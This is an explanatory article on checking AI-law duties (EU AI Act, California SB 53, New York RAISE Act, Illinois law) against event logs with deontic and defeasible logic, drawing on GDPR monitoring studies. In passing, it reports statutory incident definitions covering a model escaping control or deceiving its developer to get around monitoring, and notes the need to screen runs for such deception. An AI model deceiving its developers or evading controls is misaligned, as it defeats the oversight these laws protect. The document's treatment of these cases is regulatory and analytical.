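# Checking AI regulation duties against event logs with deontic rules

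## Legal duties, event logs and the AI rules to be tested

Legal compliance checking means writing legal duties as formal rules and using a program to check whether what an organisation did or plans to do follows them. Researchers developed it mainly for business processes, which are repeatable sequences of work such as settling an insurance claim or opening a bank account. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a systematic review of that research, covers selecting the legal requirements, turning them into rules, checking the process before, during and after it runs, and starting again when the law or the process changes. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three US states passed laws on artificial intelligence, and many of the duties in them seem similar to those this method already checks. For example, a company may have to publish a document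 before a release, report an incident within a set number of hours, or keep a file for ten years.

### Duties, logs and verdicts

The rules come from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with what people must do (obligations, written O), must not do (prohibitions, F) and may do (permissions, P). California's SB 53, the first US state law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, has examples of all three. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation, gives the full text. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, or O(publish report). It must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or F(make false statement). It may redact trade secrets in the documents it publishes, or P(redact trade secrets).

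In the standard form of the logic, prohibition and permission are both defined in terms of obligation. A prohibition on doing *a* is an obligation not to do *a*, so F(*a*) = O(not *a*). A permission to do *a* is the absence of an obligation not to do it, so P(*a*) = not O(not *a*). In a statute, a permission often also limits an obligation. The clause on trade secrets, for example, lets a developer black out half a page of its report if the redaction is necessary. Without that clause, the developer would arguably have failed to publish the report. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to treat the permission as an exception to the obligation.

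A program applies a rule to facts from an event log, a time-ordered record in which every entry has a time stamp and some data. The following log is an invented example for a developer that released three frontier models in the spring of 2027.

| Line | Time | Release | Event | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March, 09:00 | A | transparency report published | |
| 2 | 1 March, 15:00 | A | model deployed | new model |
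| 3 | 12 April, 10:00 | B | model deployed | new model |
| 4 | 13 April, 11:00 | C | model deployed | update of model A |
| 5 | 15 April, 10:00 | B | transparency report published | |

The entries that belong to one case form a trace. Here each release is a case, so the trace of release B consists of lines 3 and 5, although line 4 falls between them. Suppose the program tests the duty to publish a transparency report, which covers new models and substantially modified versions of old ones. The rule uses predicates, which are statement forms such as "model *m* was deployed at time *t*" and "a report on *m* was public at time *t*". The program fills in *m* and *t* from the log and returns a verdict on each trace. Release A satisfies the rule, since the report came out six hours before the model. Release B violates it because the report came out three days late. For release C the verdict is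 undetermined, because the log contains no report and doesn't record whether the update was a substantial modification, which would have required one. SB 53 leaves much of that decision to the developer. A large developer must publish a safety framework on how it will assess and limit severe risks, and the framework must describe how the developer decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

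Many compliance rules are as simple in form as this one. *Efficient Checking of Temporal Compliance Rules Over Business Process Event Logs* (2021) uses a small set of patterns. Some require only that an activity occur, or never occur, within a case. Others constrain the time between two activities. A rule can require that event B occur within 72 hours after event A, at least ten days after it, or at any later time.

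### Checking a design and checking a record

A program can apply the same rule to a process that nobody has run yet. If a bank has drawn up a flowchart for approving loans, the program can search the paths it allows for one that breaks a rule. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), a paper on the rule language eFLINT, distinguishes this kind of check, which compares a model of the system's design with the law, from auditing, which compares complete event logs from a past period with the law. Run-time checking, done while the log is still growing, falls between the two. Terminology varies. Some authors reserve "compliance" for designs and "conformance" for logs, while others use "conformance checking" for comparing a trace with a process model and "compliance checking" for testing a trace rule by rule.

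Checking the design of a process can prevent a violation instead of finding one. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014), which presents a checking tool named Regorous, argues that if the design is compliant and the organisation implements it faithfully, every run of the process is compliant too, and later monitoring and auditing may become unnecessary. But checking the design can take a lot of computation. As *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* explains, the number of possible states of a process explodes, and a rule that depends on data may force the program to try every value the data could take. A log contains only the values that occurred, so a program checking it does not have to try the others.

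The guarantee also fails when the people carrying out the tasks have some freedom over what they do and when. For organisations that record their activities but have no well-defined process, the Regorous paper proposes treating each logged event as a task. After each event, the tool works out which obligations and prohibitions are in force and whether the organisation has met or broken them. For an audit, it replays the whole log in the same way.

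AI developers probably resemble these organisations more than they resemble the bank with its flowchart. Training runs, evaluations and release decisions differ from one model to the next, but they still leave time-stamped records in code repositories, ticket systems and release pages. Checking the log is therefore the more promising method, but it can detect a late report only after the deadline has passed.

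### The AI rules and their dates

The duties to be tested come from four laws.

| Duties | Who owes them | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in listed uses | providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems tied to regulated products | providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: transparency (Article 50) | providers and deployers | 2 August 2026 |
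| EU AI Act: general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | providers of the models | 2 August 2025 |
| California: SB 53 | frontier developers | 1 January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: SB 315 | frontier developers | 1 January 2027, in part 1 January 2028 |

The EU AI Act, whose current wording appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for private purposes. One company can be both.

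A system counts as high-risk if the Act lists its intended use, such as filtering job applications, grading students or credit scoring. It can also count as high-risk through its link to a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift. Providers of these systems must, among other things, manage risks, write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. They must also draw up a declaration that the system conforms to the Act and keep it for ten years.

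Article 50 applies to far more companies because it covers ordinary chatbots and image generators. If a system talks to people, its provider must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, as far as this is technically feasible. Deployers must disclose deep fakes and tell people when emotion recognition is used on them. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

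The provisions on general-purpose models apply to the companies that make these models. Article 53 requires these providers to keep technical documentation up to date, give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though the provider may argue that its model is an exception. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

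The EU duties on listed high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those on systems tied to products a year later. EU legislators postponed both in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They explained that delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance a heavier burden than they expected. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. The duties on general-purpose models and most of Article 50 kept their original dates, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The amendment also added prohibitions, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material.

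Older products follow separate dates, and a formal rule has to include them:

- A generative system that was on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty.
- A general-purpose model from before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027.
- A high-risk system already on the market when its duties begin comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

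If two image generators both produced unmarked pictures in October 2026, but one went on sale in July and the other in September, only the September one could have been in breach. A program that has the date of each picture but not the date each generator went on sale cannot distinguish the two cases.

The three state laws are much narrower. They apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is ten times the EU figure. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must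 involve weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised crime or cyberattack by the model, or a model escaping control. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays until 2028 both the framework and an annual independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. It sets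 no later date for incident reports, so that duty begins when the Act takes effect.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template, so one set of rules with a few changeable numbers could cover most of all three. For example, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give New York a threshold of 100 people for catastrophic risk and a minimum training cost of $100 million. Neither figure is in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which uses the same 50 people as California and has no cost test. Experienced lawyers mixed up two versions of the statute within months, and a rule base could contain the same error.

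### Why the frontier duties are the hard case

Numerical thresholds and shared wording make parts of frontier AI law easy to formalise, but compliance with it is still harder to check than a bank's lending or a hospital's handling of patient files. One reason is that it binds very few companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that law as covering a select set of developers with the most advanced and resource-intensive models. A bank can run a new rule over thousands of similar loans, so a mistake in the rule will soon produce many absurd verdicts. A frontier developer releases perhaps a handful of major models a year, each in its own way, so a faulty rule can go unnoticed for a long time.

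Some of the most important duties also depend on events that hardly ever happen. The state laws define a critical safety incident as one of four things: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, or a model's deception of its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A year's log may contain no such incident, in which case the duty to report never arises and the log provides no evidence of whether the developer would have met it.

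The greatest difficulty is that many of the duties concern how well a developer did something. Article 55 requires model evaluation with protocols "reflecting the state of the art" and an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A log can show that an evaluation took place on 3 May, but whether it reflected the state of the art depends on what the evaluators tested, how hard they tried, and what other laboratories could do at the time. Even rules that look purely arithmetic contain words like these. For example, a large developer in any of the three states must publish a changed safety framework within 30 days, but only if the change was "material".

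In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for each later one, when a large developer fails to comply with its own safety framework. A program that checks compliance with this law would therefore also have to check compliance with the framework, which the developer wrote without formal rules in mind and can revise.

How many of these duties can a program check against a developer's records reliably enough for a regulator to act on the result, and how many must be left to human judgement?

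## Which AI duties a log can test

Before writing rules, someone has to decide which duties a log can test. Arfelt, Basin and Debois did this in *Monitoring the GDPR* (2019) for the whole General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's law on collecting and using personal data. They then turned some of its articles into rules and ran the rules on a real log. The same sorting works for AI law, but the duties on ordinary chatbots are more likely to be testable than those on frontier models.

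### How the study sorted the GDPR

The GDPR has 99 articles. Arfelt and colleagues kept a provision only if it requires someone to take a specific, observable action in response to another such action. Under the right of access, for example, a person asks a company for the data it holds on them, and the company must grant access within 30 days. A log can record both the request and the reply.

Most articles failed the test. Many, such as those that set up supervisory authorities or lay down penalties, don't concern any individual organisation. Others regulate how an organisation runs itself, for example by requiring it to appoint a data protection officer, keep its systems secure and be able to notify the authorities of a data breach. The study leaves out these duties because such actions "do not happen at scale". It also leaves out articles that depend on the content of a message or record.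 Personal data must be accurate, for instance, but a log entry showing that someone stored an address doesn't show whether the address is right.

This left parts of eight articles (5, 6, 7, 13, 15, 17, 18 and 21), which the study encodes in eleven rules. These articles are among the provisions with the highest fines, up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. The central rule, from Article 6, forbids an organisation from using personal data unless the person has consented or the organisation has claimed another legal basis. Other rules cover withdrawn consent, notice to people whose data an organisation collects, and deletion on request.

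These rules test less than the articles require. A program can check whether a company claimed a legal basis before using an address, but not whether the claim would hold up in court. Arfelt and colleagues therefore leave content to human auditors, who sample messages and documents, while the program checks that every one was sent when it should have been. The study also omits the exceptions that let a company refuse a deletion request, so a company that lawfully refused one would count as a violator unless someone had first removed the request from the log.

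Which duties count as testable is partly a choice, because it depends on how much of each duty one is willing to leave to the auditor. Article 16, the right to have wrong data corrected, seems to fit the same pattern of request and response as the right of access, yet the study groups it with the articles on content. Another team could reasonably have encoded more duties.

### Duties that no finite log can refute

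Two of the eleven rules are useless for checking a log. Under Article 5, an organisation may keep personal data no longer than its purposes require. In the study's formal version, an organisation that collects an item at time *t* deletes it at some later time *t′*. Suppose a shop collects a phone number on 1 March 2027, and ten years later the log still contains no deletion. The shop has not broken the rule as written, however long it waits, because it could still delete the number later.

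A finite log refutes a rule if no possible continuation of the log would satisfy the rule. "Delete eventually" fails this test because every log has a continuation in which the deletion comes next. A deadline changes that. If a customer requests deletion at time *t*, the company must delete the data at some *t′* with

*t* ≤ *t′* ≤ *t* + 30 days.

If a deletion request came on 1 March and the log shows no deletion through 1 April, no later event can repair the violation. A single entry can also show that a company violated a prohibition, for example by recording that it used data it had already deleted.

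The other useless rule concerns data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect only the data it needs. The study's version requires the organisation to eventually use every item it collects. This rule has no deadline either, and it is too strict because some data is needed only in rare cases, such as the emergency contacts that airlines request from passengers but hardly ever call.

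The storage duty is hard to test partly because of how it was translated into a formal rule. Article 5 requires data to be deleted when the purpose for keeping it ends, but the formal rule omits the purpose and therefore has no limit. The duty to delete data on request was equally vague, requiring deletion "without undue delay", but it became testable because a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble, sets a maximum of one month. An organisation could make the storage duty testable in a similar way by setting a retention period for each type of data and checking the log against it.

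The AI Act has the same weakness where it deals with general-purpose models. Articles 53 and 55 give no deadlines in days. They require providers to keep documentation "up-to-date" and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice for these models, which providers may use to demonstrate compliance, supplies some of the missing figures. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment. But signing is voluntary, and under the Act (Osborne Clarke's text) other providers may show "alternative adequate means of compliance". A log showing a report on day 20 would therefore not be enough, based on the Code alone, to prove that a non-signatory had broken the law.

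California sets numeric time limits for most of the acts it requires. Besides the 30-day limit for publishing a changed safety framework, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to review the framework at least once a year and to keep the unredacted version of any redacted document for five years. Summaries of risks from internal use are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. If the developer chooses its own schedule, a program has to take the interval from that written notice instead of the statute. Still, California's timing rules are much easier to test than the EU's rules for the same companies.

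### What the program found in 587 grant applications

For their case study, Arfelt and colleagues used a log from the case-management system of the Dreyer Foundation, which funds projects that develop the legal and architectural professions. The log held 12,151 events on 587 applications between December 2013 and June 2015. Its entries had titles such as "Review" and "Approve", not "consent" or "deletion", so the researchers had to work out what each meant in terms of the GDPR.

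| Log entry | Legal action |
|---|---|
| Application received | applicant consents to use of the application |
| Review | foundation uses the application |
| Approve | foundation gains a legal basis for holding the account number |
| Retract application | applicant requests deletion |
| Notify (rejected) | foundation deletes the application |
| Complete | foundation deletes the application and the account number |
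| Round ends | none |

An application counted as consent because applicants had to tick a consent box to submit the form. A script then translated the log. For application 63, for example, the translated log shows consent on 8 January 2014, followed by several uses of the application during screening and review. It then shows a legal basis for the account number on 16 April, uses of that number for the payout in June, and the deletion of both the application and the account number on 3 May 2015. The handling of this application broke none of the rules on lawful use or erasure.

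The checking tool, MonPoly, processed the translated log almost instantly and found 17 violations:

- Eight concerned lawful processing. In seven, the applicant had submitted an account number before approval, when the foundation had no basis for holding it. In the eighth, the foundation paid out money on an application that the log never recorded as approved.
- Eight concerned the right to erasure. The applicants withdrew soon after applying, and the foundation never deleted their applications.
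- One concerned the use of deleted data. The log recorded the last payment on a grant only after it had recorded the whole application as complete.

The foundation was not breaking the GDPR, which came into force almost three years after the log ended. The case study tests the method on realistic data, and the method did well. The rules were already written, so the only substantial work left was mapping the entries. Arfelt and colleagues add that none of the 17 was a false positive by the letter of the law, since a trivial mistake is still a violation.

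But that depends on the mapping, which is weak for deletion. Only "Complete" and "Notify (rejected)" count as deletions, and a withdrawn application would presumably receive neither entry. The program would then flag every withdrawal, even if an employee had erased the file by hand. It would also treat a completed application as deleted even if the file were still on the server. The study reports no comparison between the translated log and what the foundation stored. It also could not test every rule, because the log had no entries on requests for access or on data shared with other companies.

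The paper also gives two versions of the rule on deleted data. The version in the main text forbids any use after a *request* for deletion, while the one in the list of formulas forbids use after the deletion itself. If a customer requests deletion and the company opens the record on day 3 and deletes it on day 4, the company breaks the first version but not the second. The versions differ by a single predicate, which could change the verdict on thousands of cases.

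The size of the log matters less. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) describes later work in which Basin and others monitored several million log entries from the Internet Computer, a distributed computing platform.

### Sorting thirteen AI duties

The following table sorts thirteen AI duties in the same way, with the most frequent near the top. The state duties follow the wording of California law and the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*. The laws do not give frequencies, so the frequencies here are estimates for a typical company.

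| Duty | Trigger | Required act | Deadline | How often | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure (Art. 50) | a person starts using the system | tell them it is an AI | first interaction | every new user or session | whether this was obvious anyway |
| Marking (Art. 50) | the system generates content | add a machine-readable mark | first exposure | every output | whether the mark is robust enough |
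| Log retention (Arts. 19, 26) | a high-risk system creates a log entry | keep the entry | at least six months | every entry | whether the system's purpose calls for longer |
| Two-person check (Art. 14) | a biometric system identifies someone | two people confirm the match separately | before anyone acts on it | every match acted on | whether both people are competent |
| Human oversight in general (Arts. 14, 26) | a high-risk system is in use | competent people oversee it | throughout use | continuous | almost everything |
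| Risk management (Art. 9) | a provider develops a high-risk system | identify, reduce and review risks | no number, but tests before release | continuous | almost everything |
| Internal-use summaries (states) | the reporting period ends | send the state a summary of risk assessments | three months or an alternative schedule | about four times a year | whether the summary is accurate |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | a high-risk system goes on the market | write it and keep it current | before release | once per system, plus updates | whether it demonstrates compliance |
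| Training-content summary (Art. 53) | a general-purpose model goes on the market | publish the summary | none stated | once per model | whether it is "sufficiently detailed" |
| Model evaluation (Art. 55) | a model has systemic risk | evaluate it, including adversarial tests | none stated | each release or major update | whether it reflects the state of the art |
| Notice to the Commission (Art. 52) | a model meets the systemic-risk criterion | notify the Commission | two weeks | once per model | little, if the amount of computation decides |
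| Incident report (Art. 73, states) | a serious or critical incident | report it to the authority | EU 2 to 15 days, California 15 days, New York and Illinois 72 hours | rarely or never | whether the event counts as an incident |
| Following one's own safety framework (states) | whatever the framework names | whatever it promises | set by the framework | varies | much of it |

The Article 50 duties, log retention and the two-person check most resemble the rules that worked for the GDPR, because they have clear triggers, recur constantly and require little judgment. For marking, an auditor can also consult the practical steps in a voluntary code, described in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. For the two-person check, Article 12 of the Act requires remote biometric identification systems to log who verified each result.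 The log does not have to record the decision that followed, so a program would need another record to tell whether both people confirmed the match in time.

A duty can apply often and still not be testable from a log. The duty of human oversight applies for as long as a high-risk system is in use, but a log of who was on shift can't show whether those people understood the system's limits or had come to rely on it too much.

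Most of the duties specific to frontier developers are near the bottom of the table because they seldom arise. The same is true of breach notification under the GDPR, which Arfelt and colleagues put among the organisational duties. Article 33 gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the authority after it learns of a breach. That rule would be easy to write, but the study left it out because breaches are rare. Their rarity is a reason to doubt that the rule would be useful, but it would still work. The notice to the Commission under Article 52 is similar. A program could easily compare the notice's two dates, but a developer might need that comparison only once or twice a year.

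Model evaluation is harder to test because it is rare and a matter of judgement. The Act gives no date for it, but the Code of Practice helps to supply one. According to Georgetown University's CSET, providers must carry out the Code's risk management process before major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an old one. A program could therefore check that an evaluation report existed before each release, but an auditor would have to judge the report's quality, because an empty file with the right name and date would pass the program's check.

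A developer's duty to follow its own safety framework can fall almost anywhere in the table, because the developer writes the framework. If it promises that two employees will approve every access to a model's weights, each access can be checked against the log. If it promises to consider outside testing where appropriate, no log can show that it broke the promise. Developers therefore have a reason to stay vague, since precise promises make violations easier to prove. New York's law leaves slightly less room for vagueness, because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California's requires only a description of how the developer approaches it.

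### Do rare duties need a program?

Arfelt and colleagues wanted automation because organisations process personal data far too often for anyone to check by hand. Hublet, Basin and Krstić likewise argue in *Enforcing the GDPR* that manual controls backed by audits scale poorly. The argument also applies to Article 50, which the European Commission connects with the risk of misinformation and manipulation "at scale". If a chatbot starts 100,000 sessions with new users a day, its provider must account for 36.5 million disclosures a year.

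A large frontier developer that releases five models in a year has far less to check. Under SB 53, it owes five transparency reports, about four summaries of internal risks and one review of its framework. A lawyer with a list of dates could check all ten in an afternoon, which is probably less time than it would take to explain the law to a programmer. Automation therefore seems unnecessary for duties to publish or file something. The one exception might be the duty to keep documents for years, which people easily forget once staff leave and systems change.

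A large number of events does not by itself justify automation either. The disclosure duty in Article 50 concerns how a provider designs its system. If the same code shows the same notice in every session, 36.5 million checks mostly repeat one test, and inspecting the code would take less work. The log becomes useful when sessions differ, for example when an update removes the notice on older phones or one translation lacks it. The grant applications varied much more because people handled them one at a time, so each was a new opportunity for a mistake.

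The objection is weaker for incident reports because, although the reports are rare, looking for incidents is constant work. Finding out whether a model has deceived its developer to get around monitoring requires examining a very large number of ordinary runs. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that early signs of an incident are often scattered, and that other parties may have overwritten or lost them by the time the provider learns of the incident. The Commission therefore considers it essential for providers to track and document relevant information continuously, before anything serious occurs.

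This is a good argument for automatic record-keeping and screening, but a weaker one for deontic rules. Once someone has recognised an incident, checking whether the report went out within 72 hours only requires subtracting one timestamp from another. Recognising the incident is harder, and a person or another program has to do it first. A formal rule cannot do this unless someone has already defined what deception looks like in the log.

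Rules are more useful for checking the routine commitments behind a rare duty. A developer may never have to report a stolen model, but if it commits in its framework to logging and approving every access to the weights, its log would record events each day. A program could check these events as it checked the grant applications, and a missing approval might reveal a weakness before anyone exploited it.

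The balance also depends on who does the checking. A hospital that uses a high-risk system may see one serious incident in ten years, but a national authority receives reports from every provider with an incident in its country and could reasonably check all those reports with one deadline rule. A state regulator of frontier developers covers so few companies that their combined filings might come to only a few dozen a year.

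## Writing a duty as a deontic rule

Most duties that a log can test require someone to act before a deadline once something happens. Duties that arise only after someone has breached another duty are harder to write down. For example, Article 16 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to ensure that its high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements. If the provider considers, or has reason to consider, that a system it has put on the market does not conform, Article 20 requires it to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. The most studied deontic logic can't represent the two articles together without either producing a contradiction or losing the duty to correct.

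### How the standard logic breaks

Standard deontic logic goes back to work by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. It adds the operator O to ordinary logic. O(*p*) is true if *p* holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible course of events in which everyone does what they ought to do. Lawniczak (2025), in *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning*, a master's thesis on formalising the AI Act, gives its two main axioms. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", they are:

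- K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O(*p*) → O(*q*))
- D: O(*p*) → ¬O(¬*p*)

Axiom K lets us derive a duty from another duty and a conditional one. If a developer ought to release a model, and ought to publish a report if it releases the model, then it ought to publish the report. Axiom D rules out contradictory duties, so nobody can have both a duty to publish a report and a duty not to publish it.

This is enough for plain duties. Lawniczak encoded part of Article 5, which lists prohibited AI practices, in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. Isabelle includes Sledgehammer, which searches for a proof of a statement, and Nitpick, which searches for a model, a small imaginary situation that makes the statements true or shows that one of them can be false. In the test case, an AI system used subliminal techniques, was meant to distort people's behaviour, and caused physical harm. Sledgehammer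 proved that the system ought to be prohibited. Without the fact about the system's purpose, the conclusion no longer followed, and Nitpick found a counterexample. Both results are correct, but "this system ought to be prohibited" doesn't state what a company must or must not do. To check a sales log, a program would need the rule "the company must not sell this system".

Duties that follow a breach are harder to write as deontic rules. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) puts Article 20 in the form of a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. As *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) retells the puzzle, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, and it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. He doesn't go. These four statements seem compatible,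 but translating them directly into standard deontic logic produces a contradiction.

In the version for Article 20, *c* means that the system conforms and *k* means that the provider corrects it.

1. The system ought to conform: O(*c*).
2. If it does not conform, the provider ought to correct it: ¬*c* → O(*k*).
3. It ought to be that if the system conforms, the provider does not correct it: O(*c* → ¬*k*).
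4. The system does not conform: ¬*c*.

The contradiction takes four more steps:

5. O(*k*), from lines 2 and 4.
6. O(*c*) → O(¬*k*), from line 3 by axiom K.
7. O(¬*k*), from lines 1 and 6.
8. ¬O(¬*k*), from line 5 by axiom D.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Lawniczak showed how this affects a rule base, using a closely related duty from the 2021 draft of the Act that requires providers to inform the national authorities if a system does not conform. Sledgehammer proved that the provider ought to inform the authorities about the system, that it ought not to, and that the AI system ought to kill everyone. A compliance checker built on these rules could return any verdict on any log.

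Moving the operator to the front of line 2, to give O(¬*c* → *k*), removes the contradiction but also the duty to correct. The conditional now applies only to ideal worlds, where the system conforms. If the system does not conform in the actual world, but in the only ideal world it conforms and nobody corrects it, then all four lines are true and O(*k*) is false. The new line 2 adds nothing, because it follows from line 1 whatever *k* stands for. Lines 1 and 3 still yield O(¬*k*), so the provider of a faulty system would have a duty not to correct it.

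The English wording of a duty does not determine where the operator belongs. Lawniczak and Benzmüller word the duty to correct as "It ought to be that if", which suggests an O before the whole conditional, but their code puts the O inside it. People who translate statutes make this choice for every conditional duty, often without noticing.

### Making the duty conditional

Logicians have proposed repairs for more than fifty years. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists several, including logics in which obligations change over time and dyadic deontic logic. Dyadic deontic logic replaces O(*k*) with O(*k* | ¬*c*), which means "*k* is obligatory given that the system does not conform". The condition is part of the operator, so the person writing the rule doesn't have to decide whether to put O before or after an "if".

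Lawniczak and Benzmüller use the version by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. A model lists what is obligatory in each context, which is a set of possible worlds. O(*k* | ¬*c*) is true if *k* is on the list for the worlds in which the system does not conform. The duty to correct and the supposed duty not to correct, O(¬*k* | *c*), therefore belong to different contexts.

Carmo and Jones also distinguish ideal duties from actual ones. An ideal duty depends on what could have happened if people had acted differently, and an actual duty depends on what can still happen. Suppose a company sells a recruitment filter without the required logging on 1 March 2028. On 2 March it can no longer undo that sale, but it can still add the logging. The company has violated its ideal duty to sell a conforming filter, and it now has an actual duty to correct the one it sold.

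When Lawniczak switched the example about informing the authorities to this logic, the absurd results disappeared. Nitpick found a model, which shows the rules are consistent. Sledgehammer proved the duty to inform the authorities but found no proof that the AI system ought to kill everyone.

But the encoding does not use the repair. In Lawniczak's file, O(*k*) is shorthand for "*k* is obligatory given anything", so the condition is still outside the operator. In the two-world model that Nitpick returned, informing the authorities and not informing them are both obligatory. The conflict remains, but Sledgehammer can no longer use it to prove everything else.

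Using the condition properly exposes another problem. The conditions that Lawniczak lists for the logic allow the following argument, where *q* is any act that is possible when the system does not conform:

1. The system ought to conform, so it ought to be that the system conforms or *q* happens.
2. A duty that holds in general also holds in a narrower context, provided that someone could still meet it there. "The system conforms or *q* happens" is therefore obligatory given that the system does not conform.
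3. In that context, *q* is the only way to meet the duty. So O(*q* | ¬*c*).

If *q* is "the provider deletes its test results", a provider with a faulty system has a duty to delete its test results. The logic avoids outright contradiction but produces duties that nobody wrote. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) cites a 2017 paper by Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen on a conflict between some of Carmo and Jones's conditions. It also cites a revised logic that Carmo and Jones published in 2022. The Isabelle version in the AI Act experiments dates from 2018, before that revision.

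### Rules that other rules can defeat

Compliance checkers such as Regorous use a different repair, defeasible deontic logic. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes it as a combination of deontic operators with a logic built for exceptions. A rule has the form

*r*: *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ ⇒O *c*

If the conditions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ all hold, *c* is obligatory unless another rule defeats *r*. The conditions can be facts or duties the program has already derived. For example, the rule "incident(*i*) ⇒O report(*i*)" creates a duty to report each incident in the log.

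For duties that follow a breach, the logic has a special connective, ⊗. Article 20 then becomes

high_risk(*s*), on_market(*s*) ⇒O conform(*s*) ⊗ correct(*s*)

In this compensation chain, the system ought to conform, and if it does not, the provider ought to correct it. Adding the doubtful third line of the puzzle as a separate rule, conform(*s*) ⇒O ¬correct(*s*), causes no contradiction. That rule applies only to a system that does conform. A duty to conform does not trigger it, because the logic has no axiom like K that would carry duties through conditionals.

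The chain also changes what counts as compliance. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. The customer misses the first two chances and pays the full amount with 10% interest. The customer has complied with the contract if one chain expresses these terms, but has violated two rules if three separate rules express them.

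*ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* calls a trace strongly compliant if it contains no violation, and weakly compliant if someone has compensated for every violation. Weak compliance makes more sense for a contract, where both sides have agreed on the price of paying late, than for a public duty. If the rule for New York were "report the incident within 72 hours ⊗ pay the fine", a developer that hid an incident and later paid would count as weakly compliant. A regulator would presumably want the result to show the original breach, even after a perfect correction. For AI law it is therefore safer to write separate rules, or to use chains only in a program that reports strong and weak compliance separately.

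### Exceptions and permissions

Article 5 prohibits the police from using real-time remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in public places, unless the use is strictly necessary for one of a few listed objectives. Governatori and colleagues formalise an Australian law with the same structure, which forbids people to engage in credit activities unless they hold a licence. Following their pattern, Article 5 needs two rules and a priority:

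- *r*₁: real_time_id(*s*), public_place(*s*), police_use(*s*) ⇒O ¬use(*s*)
- *r*₂: strictly_necessary(*s*) ⇒P use(*s*)
- *r*₂ > *r*₁

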